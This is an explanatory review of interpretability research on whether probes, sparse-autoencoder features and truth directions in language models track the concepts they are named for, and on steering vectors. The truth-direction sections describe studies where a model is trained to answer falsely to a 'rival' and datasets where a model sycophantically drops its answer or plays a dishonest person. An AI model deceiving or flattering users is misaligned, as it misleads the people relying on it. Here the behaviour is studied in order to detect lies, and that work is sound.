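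Here $x$ is the original text, $x'$ is the edited text and $s$ is the probe's score. The sign is positive when the edit gives the text the value of $R$ that usually accompanied the concept in the training data, and negative when it removes that value. The denominator is the average gap in score between texts with and without the concept. A value of 0 means the edits cause no net shift, and a value of 1 means changing the rival moves the score as far as changing the concept does.

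For $s = C + 0.6R$, adding the rival raises the score by 0.6. If the rival is equally common with and without the concept, the gap in the denominator is 1, and the sensitivity is correctly 0.6. If the two properties agreed in 90% of the texts, the gap would grow to 1.48, because texts with the concept would usually contain the rival too, and the sensitivity would appear to be only 0.41. Klein therefore computes the gap on texts in which the two properties are unrelated.

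He tested two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four pairs of concept and rival. For each pair, he fitted 70 ordinary probes per model, varying the layer and the fitting method. He also controlled how often the concept and the rival agreed in the training data. The table gives results for 90% agreement, for probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01.

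| Concept | Rival | Edits that passed the checks | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service in a restaurant review | Good food | 41% of 210 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon rather than nurse in a biography | Gender | 93% of 1,561 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative opinion in an Amazon review | Words such as "not" | 58% of 1,427 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
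| Negative opinion in an Amazon review | Words such as "I" | 68% of 1,083 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

Some occupation probes were thus more than four times as sensitive to gender as others that were equally accurate. Such differences could not be detected from the probes' response to the concept either. Every restaurant probe close to the best in accuracy responded almost fully to edits of the service opinion, whether or not it was sensitive to the food.

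These figures depend on the quality of the edits. People had written the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others. For instance, it replaced "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation without changing the opinion. The same model and a Qwen model then judged all the edits, so the first model was judging its own edits except in the restaurant reviews. Each judge saw the two texts in random order and wasn't told which was edited or what was supposed to differ. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found the concept unchanged, the text no less fluent and no other major change of meaning. Both also had to find that the rival had changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where Klein checked this with a word list.

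Klein also tested the judges. Human readers had labeled the restaurant edits, and by their labels 94% of the pairs the judges accepted were correct, compared with 83% of all the pairs. But the judges also rejected half of the good edits. Klein then planted errors in edits that had already passed. When he reversed the opinion, changed the occupation or garbled the text, both judges missed the error at most 10% of the time. They were worse at noticing small changes of fact. Two other language models rated 12% to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as faulty, mostly because the new wording had weakened or altered the opinion.

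Any edit may move a score a little. To measure this, Klein made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms and changed neither the concept nor the rival. These edits typically shifted the score by 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap, far less than the food edits did. The weakest negation results, at 0.03, fall within the placebo range and are therefore close to nothing.

In the Amazon reviews, negations appear in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both (66% and 68%). But when Klein selected training reviews so that each of these two rivals agreed with the opinion 90% of the time, typical probes became more sensitive to first-person words (0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (0.05 to 0.06). The selection of training texts had created a dependence on first-person words that has no basis in how people write reviews.

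When the training data was balanced so that the rival was equally common with and without the concept, net sensitivity fell to within 0.08 of zero for gender and both Amazon rivals. It still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 among the most accurate Qwen probes for restaurant service. The net figure understates how much scores moved, because some edits raised the score and others lowered it. The typical shift regardless of sign was 0.25, compared with 0.06 for the placebos, although the placebo edits were smaller.

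Part of the reason is that the service and food directions overlap, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 in the restaurant reviews. At a cosine of 0.7, moving the activations one unit along the food direction raises the service score by 0.7, even if the training data were perfectly balanced. Both directions may contain a general "good opinion" component. A service direction computed as a simple difference between averages keeps this overlap, but training a probe to classify can turn the direction partly away from food, as happened with Klein's probe.

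A researcher who has labels for the rival can also erase it. Among texts with the same concept value, Klein took the difference between the average activations with and without the rival, then removed that direction before training the probe. The occupation probe's sensitivity to gender in Qwen fell from 0.22 to 0.07 with no meaningful loss of accuracy. For restaurant service, sensitivity fell from 0.83 to 0.34. Because erasure uses an average difference, it can leave behind anything that varies from text to text.

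Choosing a better probe also helps. Klein compared the usual choice, the probe with the highest accuracy on development data, with the probe that best ranked the conflict cases. For Qwen and restaurant service, choosing by conflict cases reduced sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 and lowered AUROC by about 0.01. When the candidates included erased probes, sensitivity fell to 0.34. Choosing a probe this way requires labels for the rival but no edited texts.

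Some rival features cannot be changed on their own. In another experiment, Klein tried to change which group an online comment mentioned without changing how toxic the comment was, but the judges rejected most of the swaps. If a comment accuses a baker of discriminating against a gay couple, replacing "gay" with "straight" changes the accusation as well as the group.

A failed edit test is mainly evidence against the researcher's probe. The model may well have a cleaner direction for service, which training the probe on balanced data would reveal. A score's high sensitivity to food also does not mean that the model confuses food with service when it answers a question. Klein states that his measures concern what a score tracks in text, not how the model uses that score.

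### Searching for counterexamples

Researchers can edit an input to test a rival explanation only after they have thought of that explanation. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) suspected that SAE features others had reported as encoding reasoning might be responding to something else, but they had no list of specific alternatives. These features are more active on step-by-step worked answers than on ordinary text. But worked answers are also full of stock phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down", and any of thousands of these could be the real trigger.

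Ma and colleagues first give a mathematical reason to expect such features. They write the activation on reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the token "wait". The random vector $g$ is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions and stands for the many ways of wording and organising the same reasoning. All the directions are perpendicular, and the autoencoder's dictionary contains every one of them. The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ then has a simple effect. It shrinks each coordinate of $h$ by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. A large cue survives, but $g$ consists of many small coordinates, and most of them vanish.

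Suppose $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $g$ covers 100 directions. The cue and the rest then have the same expected squared length, 1. The cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The others have a typical size of 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.2. The theorem states that the expected squared length that survives from $g$ is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

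In this example $u = 2$ and the bound is about 0.05. If $g$ covered 400 directions, it would be below 0.0001.

The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction in the network. If it did, the autoencoder could keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue. The theorem therefore explains how a "reasoning" feature could turn out to be a cue detector, but it is not evidence that any particular feature is one. Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate their experiments.

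Under one test, a feature counts as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria. It must be much more active on reasoning text than on other text, stay inactive on other text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore", and stay active when a paraphrase changes the wording of reasoning text but keeps the logic. The second and third criteria correspond to the two kinds of conflict case, which are cue without reasoning and reasoning without cue.

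To find candidate features, the researchers compared web text with two collections of written-out reasoning, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions. They split all the text into 64-token pieces and took each feature's highest activation in each piece. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They did this in 22 configurations, which covered six models and included some changes of layer, dataset and ranking method.

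The next step was token injection. For each feature, they identified the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active, and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text, typically three tokens in a passage of 64. They compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{injected}} - \bar{a}_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

If a feature averages 10 on ordinary text with a standard deviation of 5, and the insertions raise the average to 14, then $d$ is 0.8. The researchers called a feature token-driven if $d$ was 0.8 or more, partially token-driven from 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven from 0.2 to 0.5. They called it context-dependent if $d$ was below 0.2 or the result was not statistically significant. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and used whichever had the largest effect.

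In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates were at least weakly token-driven. Between 23% and 66% reached the threshold for a large effect, but no more than 8% did in additional runs on two older Gemma 2 models. A feature with a small effect, such as $d = 0.3$, responds to the inserted words but might respond much more to something else, so it could be a mixture, like the score $C + \alpha R$.

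Comparing the injected text with real reasoning is more informative. Ma and colleagues did this for one layer of Gemma-3-12B. Mean activation across the features was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injecting a few tokens and 558 on reasoning text, so the injection closed 94% of the gap. However, a few very active features can dominate a mean. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, and by that measure the injection closed only about 36% of the gap.

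For the context-dependent features, the researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. They gave Gemini each feature's top tokens and some of the reasoning passages that activated the feature most. Gemini proposed a description of the pattern that activated the feature, then wrote two kinds of text. The first was ordinary text that fitted the pattern, which counted as a false positive if the feature reached at least half of its highest activation on the original reasoning. The second was a paraphrase of the reasoning that left out the pattern, which counted as a false negative if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini could write five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

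None of the 248 features examined in this way in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini rated 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. One feature had looked like a planning feature but was active on the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". It responded to passages about coring an apple and about spotting a suitcase at the airport. Gemini described the pattern first and then wrote these passages to fit it, so the responses are better evidence than stray errors would be, because the rival label predicted them.

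### Could any feature pass?

Ma and colleagues' results concern only single features that researchers select by comparing activations on two kinds of text. They acknowledge that a feature might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, and so fail the criteria without being a mere cue detector. Reasoning might also be spread over many features, or take a form that no single direction captures. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders can't represent anything about reasoning.

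A more basic worry is that a long enough search will find errors in almost any feature. Suppose a feature responds correctly to 90% of the texts that Gemini writes to fool it. Ten rounds would test it on 50 texts of each kind. If the errors are independent, there is about a 79% chance that at least three texts of each kind fool the feature, which is enough for a full set of counterexamples.

Most features failed faster than that. Ma and colleagues report search times for 153 features, and three quarters of the searches finished within two rounds. To finish in two rounds, Gemini needed at least three successes among ten texts of each kind, so these features had an error rate of at least 30% on the targeted texts. These errors were too common to be rare exceptions that only a long search would find in a nearly perfect detector. The feature rankings also suggest a problem, independently of the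 search. A feature for reasoning in general should rank highly on both the mathematics and the general questions, but in the Gemma 3 models only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists.

The classification of the counterexamples is less secure. In one supposedly non-reasoning passage, a narrator checks a car's tyres by looking up the recommended pressure and working out which tyre looks low. Many people would call that simple reasoning. Some of the paraphrases, on the other hand, lose the reasoning they were supposed to keep. One reduced a step-by-step discussion of the ethical issues in AI development to a flat statement that the risks are greatest when developers collect data. A reasoning feature should be less active on that version, because the steps are gone. Other paraphrases are fair, such as one that still subtracts four stickers from seven to find how many remain.

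So it is unclear how many of the counterexamples are sound, and the answer depends partly on what counts as "reasoning". Gemini both wrote the texts and judged them, so there was no independent check that each paraphrase preserved the logic. It would be natural to add a separate judge model that isn't told which text was edited, like the Qwen judge in Klein's checks.

Researchers could test the criteria themselves with a positive control, running the same search on a feature whose label is already well supported to see whether it passes. The 22 configurations contain no such feature. The layer-18 coffee feature in Llama 3.1 8B, which responds to German and Japanese passages about the drink, would be a reasonable choice. If Gemini could write three texts about tea that activated it and three about coffee that didn't, a score of 0 out of 248 would be weaker evidence about reasoning than it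 seems.

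## Do truth directions in language models track truth?

A truth direction is a direction in a model's activations along which true statements score higher than false ones. Researchers have found such directions in many language models, and since 2023 they have argued about whether truth is the right label. True statements tend to be more probable as text than false ones, and more people believe them. A direction that tracked either property would look like a truth direction on most data.

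### The negation test

Azaria and Mitchell published an influential early probe in 2023. They collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as animals, cities and chemical elements, about half of them true. They ran the statements through OPT-6.7B, a language model from Facebook, and trained a small neural network to tell from its activations which statements were true. When they trained the probe on five subjects, it also did fairly well on the sixth.

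Burns and colleagues had developed a probe that needs no true/false labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe's outputs for the two sentences are $p^+$ and $p^-$, training minimises the average of

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small if the outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small if one output is near 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The formula does not depend on which sentence is true.

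In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both probes on LLaMA 30B, an early open model with 60 layers, and tested them on negated statements. For example, they changed "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Negation reverses the truth value but keeps the subject matter, so a truth probe should reverse its answer. The table gives the accuracy of the probes trained on labels. About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

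| Statements tested | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, after training on negated company statements | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated company statements | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated company statements, after training on negated facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

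The probes' accuracy on negated facts, 37% to 41%, suggests that "not" affected their scores but not enough. If "not" had no effect, a probe would misclassify a negated fact whenever it classified the original correctly, so its accuracy would fall from about 82% to about 18%. A probe for "true and contains no negation" would classify every negated statement as false and be right about half the time. The observed accuracy lies between these two figures.

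The CCS probes reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At layer 60, the probe's average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so it had learned to detect negation. Burns and colleagues had anticipated this problem and rescaled the two groups of activations separately to hide the difference, but that did not prevent it here.

Levinstein and Herrmann add that better rescaling would not solve the underlying problem. For any property $P$, the probability that a sentence is true and has $P$, plus the probability that it is false or lacks $P$, equals 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore satisfy the first term as well as a probe for truth can.

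These results count against the labels of particular probes. They leave open whether LLaMA 30B has a truth variable that the probes missed.

### Truth or probable text?

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) looked for a variable that encodes truth in three LLaMA-2 models, using statements simple enough for the models to understand. It defines truth as factuality, meaning whether a plain declarative statement such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is correct. This excludes correct answers to questions, insincere opinions and falsehoods that a user has asked for.

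One alternative they wanted to rule out was that the direction encodes how probable the text is. Truth correlated with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement at 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and at 0.95 for statements about Spanish translations ("The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'"). Negation reverses the relationship, with correlations of −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. The negated sets therefore contain many statements that are probable but false, or true but improbable.

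Marks and Tegmark also made a dataset, "likely", that is unrelated to factual truth. It contains 10,000 texts that end in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable one. Probes trained to tell these apart classified the Spanish translations well, as the correlation of 0.95 would predict, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements were the less probable ones. Text probability can't explain why probes trained on city statements and their negations generalised much better, including to negated translations.

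The steering experiment was less clear. Marks and Tegmark gave the model two translations marked TRUE or FALSE, then a third translation to mark. They scaled each direction so that adding it would move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by the probe. They then added the direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one.

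Let $PD$ be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over many statements. Write $PD^+$ for true statements, $PD^-$ for false ones, and $PD^-_*$ for false ones after steering. The normalized indirect effect is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}.$$

If false statements average −0.5, true ones average 0.5 and steering raises the false ones to 0.2, the effect is 0.7. A value of 0 means steering did nothing, and a value of 1 means the model marked false statements TRUE as confidently as it marks true ones. The formula for steering true statements toward FALSE swaps the roles of the true and false statements.

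| Texts used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Likely" texts | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These directions are differences between averages. The "likely" direction classifies truth poorly, but it shifted the 13B model's judgements more than half as far as the direction computed from true and false statements did. Marks and Tegmark list this among their unanswered questions.

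The choice of test statements may be part of the explanation. All of them were affirmative Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95. The experiment therefore contained almost no conflict cases, and pushing an activation towards "probable" should have nearly the same effect as pushing it towards "true". Steering on negated translations would be more informative, because a direction for probable text should push the model towards the wrong answer there. Another possibility is that the model uses a sentence's probability as one clue to its truth, in which case the "likely" direction would affect the judgement without encoding truth.

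### A truth axis and a polarity axis

Marks and Tegmark found a pattern that later explained many of the negation failures. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and eventually aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the early layers might represent "close association", as between Beijing and China, which correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

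Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into an explicit model. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is approximately

$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the dataset. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

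Suppose activations have two entries, with $\mu = (0, 0)$, $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. A researcher who has only affirmative statements subtracts the false activation, $(-1, -2)$, from the true one, $(1, 2)$, and gets the direction $(2, 4)$. A statement with activation $(x, y)$ then scores $2x + 4y$.

| Statement | Truth | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (1, 2) | 10 |
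| Paris is in Italy. | false | (−1, −2) | −10 |
| Paris is not in Italy. | true | (1, −2) | −6 |
| Paris is not in France. | false | (−1, 2) | 6 |

The direction classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. If the researcher instead averages over all four statements, the second entries cancel and the direction becomes $(2, 0)$, which classifies all four correctly.

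The second entry is 2 for sentences that mention Paris and France and −2 for those that mention Paris and Italy, so in this example "the two names belong together" would be a good label for $t_P$. Truth is the product of this association and the sentence's polarity, much as a disc's colour in Othello is the product of "mine" and whose turn it is.

The model also predicts when a direction learned from affirmative statements will work on negated ones. That direction is proportional to $t_G + t_P$. Relative to $\mu$, a true negated statement lies at $t_G - t_P$, and the dot product of the two is

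$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2.$$

The probe works on negations if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, reverses their labels if $t_P$ is longer, and can't separate true negations from false ones if the lengths are equal.

In layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. On topics left out of training, $t_P$ had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Two dimensions accounted for over 60% of the variation related to truth, and adding German translations or statements with "and" or "or" did not reveal a third dimension of similar size. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics, so some information about truth is evidently specific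 to a topic.

The result also holds in a much smaller model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found that a direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements.

This account explains how Levinstein and Herrmann's probes could fail on a model that does represent truth. It may also explain why training on some negated statements helped so little. For the test on negated facts, the training set had roughly 16,000 affirmative statements and only 550 negated ones, so the probes could fit most of it while still relying on $t_P$. Bürger and colleagues used equal numbers of each.

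This does not show that $t_G$ encodes truth. Bürger and colleagues did not change any activations, so they have no evidence that the model uses the direction, and they acknowledge that other kinds of statement might reveal further structure. The equation also includes only truth and polarity, so $t_G$ would capture any property that correlates with truth in both affirmative and negated statements.

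### Which model, and which layer?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, disputed Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation, arguing that the inconsistency lay in the language model and not in the probe. For each of six topics, they trained simple probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The bar was low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success. To check that the probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves, the researchers also tested probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

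They probed each model at a single layer, and the choice of layer can reverse the result. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes began to classify negated statements correctly too.

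Over the same layers, $t_G$ replaces $t_P$ as the stronger axis. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in later layers $t_G$ explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes the stage of processing at the layer Bürger and colleagues happened to choose. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at about the same layer, where the two axes are nearly equal and small differences between topics could decide which axis a probe follows. Success on four of six topics is about what one would expect there, so their comparison of models may partly reflect differences in the layers probed.

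The changeover doesn't happen at the same depth in every model. Vicidomini's affirmative direction was still backwards about halfway through the small Qwen model. Depth alone also can't explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used the last few layers of LLaMA 30B, where $t_G$ should have been well established. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models often contain components that process negation correctly even when they answer negated questions wrongly. They traced the errors to attention in late layers that promotes simple shortcuts, and ablating it greatly improved the answers. Similar attention might explain the failure in LLaMA 30B, but they studied two other models.

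Truth probes can also fail on statements more complicated than those they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on a two-city version had an AUROC of only 0.57 on these five-city statements, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on them. Truth might lie along a different direction when the model has to count. Alternatively, the model might not have computed the answer by the end of the sentence, in which case the second probe relied on some other cue. Comparing the probes with the model's own answers would help decide between these explanations, but Poulis and colleagues did not examine those answers.

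Researchers also have to choose which token's activations to read. "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" end in different words, so the activations there differ even if the model computes nothing about truth. Vicidomini ended each sentence with a full stop and read the activation there, so that the last token was always the same. Without the full stop, the apparently simple truth direction was partly a direction for the final word. The AUROC averaged 0.534 across six models even before the first layer. A single direction also appeared to capture nearly everything a full probe could find, with an average gap of 0.016 between them, compared with 0.094 with the full stop.

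### Truth or the coming answer?

The statements discussed so far stood alone, but when a prompt asks a question, the model must also prepare a reply. The reply is another variable that a probe direction might encode instead of truth. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made Poulis and colleagues' probe directions almost perpendicular to those found without the question.

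Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game to separate the truth from the model's reply. The prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. It replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by tracking a particular letter.

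On trials with an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe on those trials to predict either one produces the same probe. On trials with a rival player, the two labels are always opposites, so a probe with AUROC $a$ for truth has AUROC $1 - a$ for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More of the same trials would not separate the two labels.

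Jayabahu used rewards to train a Gemma-2-9B model on the game until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the test. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on those rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still encoded the true bit, and the first probe scored low because of what it had learned to detect. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

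Two other models, trained on the same task, gave rival players the same answer whatever the bit was. Their ally-trained probes did not reverse, scoring 0.815 and 0.969 for truth, although the prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth. This suggests that the reversed probes tracked the answer the model was about to give, not the one the task prescribed. Jayabahu does not report the direct comparison that would settle this. The "truth" in this game is also a value the model only has to copy from the prompt, so the results may not carry over to facts it must recall.

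In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used more natural questions, showing a model its own answer to a question and asking, "Is the proposed answer correct?" A direction from the last layer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.815. When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the same direction's AUROC fell to 0.650. It fell to 0.640 when they kept the original question but told the model to use "No" for correct, which suggests that the direction partly followed the word "Yes".

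To remove this influence, Jang and colleagues took the model's activations for the same input under two instructions and subtracted one from the other, so that the difference came from the instruction. They found the directions in which such differences were largest, usually about eight, and removed them from the probe direction $w$. If the columns of $E$ are those directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the new direction is $w - EE^\top w$. Its AUROC was 0.802 for the "incorrect" question and 0.781 when "No" meant correct, although neither condition had been used to find the removed directions.

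Halfway through the models, the original direction did about equally well under all three instructions (0.781 to 0.786). Nine tenths of the way through, it scored 0.813 for the ordinary question but only 0.632 for the "incorrect" one. Similarly, in every reversed case Jayabahu plotted, the ally-trained probe had classified the truth perfectly at some earlier layer. A direction found in early layers can therefore reflect association instead of truth, and one found in late layers can reflect the answer the model is about to give. Middle layers look like the best place to search for a truth direction, although the right depth varies between models and tasks.

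### One direction or several?

A probe may also fail on new data because it captures only one of several truth directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: truths by definition, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

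The same probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on two further datasets. In one, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. The researchers conclude that general and narrow truth directions coexist, and that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that no general direction exists.

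That conclusion is reasonable, but "truth" is the wrong name for the combined probe's direction. A direction for factual truth should score close to 0 on the dishonest-person data, because the true statements there are labeled "lie". The combined probe scored high there because it ranked false statements above true ones, so its direction is closer to honesty, as the researchers defined it, than to truth. The single-source probes scored near 0.55 on that dataset, which fits neither truth nor honesty.

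Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to a single axis from false to true because a model may have no information about a statement. An ordinary probe must still place such a statement on the axis, often with high confidence. They trained separate probes for true, false and neither on 16 models, and found that true and false were not simple opposites and that "neither" had its own signal. Their "neither" statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so that signal might only reflect unfamiliar names. Statements about real but obscure towns would be a useful conflict case.

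They also point out that training labels come from human knowledge. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau would have no information about whether the sentence is true. A low truth score would not be a reason to trust the probe in that case.

Truth scores also depend on the surrounding text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put a related sentence before the one being scored. A description of four children playing in water, for example, should raise the score of "The children are wet." The probes generally responded to such premises, and moving a premise's representation along the probe's direction also affected the score of the sentence that followed. Such a direction might represent "true given what the text has stated" rather than truth about the world. But unrelated premises, and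 even strings of random characters, often changed the scores too, which neither interpretation predicts.

### Common belief

With suitable training data and a well-chosen layer, researchers can separate truth from text probability, word association and the upcoming answer, but none of these studies has separated it from common belief. Marks and Tegmark say that their uncontroversial statements can't distinguish "true" from "widely believed" or "believed by educated people", and Schouten and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. Testing with negated statements doesn't help. People who believe that Paris is in France also believe that it is not in Italy, so a direction that encodes common belief would also pass the test.

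The conflict cases would be popular misconceptions, such as "Bats are blind," which a truth direction should score low and a common-belief direction should score high. The researcher would first have to check that the model rejects the misconception when asked, since otherwise it may have learned the error. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, contains some suitable material. Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.792 on ordinary facts and 0.638 on a mixture of those facts and TruthfulQA items. Common belief could have caused part of the drop, but Vicidomini attributes most of it to the greater variety of the mixture, and the experiment can't distinguish the two effects.

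Even if a direction separated true statements from common misconceptions, it could still encode "believed by experts", because researchers rely on experts to know that bats can see. Levinstein and Herrmann list several properties of this kind, including "true and verifiable" and "accepted by the scientific community". To separate truth from verifiability, a researcher would need true statements that nobody can verify, but nobody could label those correctly. A researcher could avoid this problem by training a small model on documents about an invented world, where the researcher decides what is true and can make most of the documents wrong.

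## What does pushing a variable up or down show about what it encodes?

Researchers can also create conflict cases inside the network by steering a variable up or down, then check which label predicts the model's response. Most steering experiments instead show only that steering with a direction named after a concept makes the output show more of that concept, which rival labels often predict too. For example, the direction for probable text made LLaMA-2 models more likely to mark false statements TRUE, although it was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Likewise, adding a "desperate" vector should make a reply sound desperate whether the vector encodes the emotion or only its vocabulary.

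### Different directions, same behaviour

Steering results also leave open which direction matters. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's output scores respond to small changes in an activation. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes the scores by about $\alpha J v$. If another vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and $v + v_0$ steers the model just as $v$ does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that large language models normally have many directions like $v_0$, so behaviour alone can't single out one steering vector.

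Knowing that a vector steers well is not enough to know what it measures on ordinary text. Suppose activations have two entries and later layers use only the first. Adding (1, 2) or (1, −2) to the activations then has the same effect on the output, although the cosine between the two vectors is −0.6. But when the vectors are used as probes, a text with activation (0, 1) scores 2 on the first and −2 on the second.

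Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts, then made an altered version by adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1. Classifiers scored the outputs for the trait. Scores under the original and altered vectors differed by an average Cohen's $d$ of 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that the researchers treated as negligible. They also compared each steering vector with the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the largest difference in effect was about 0.25.

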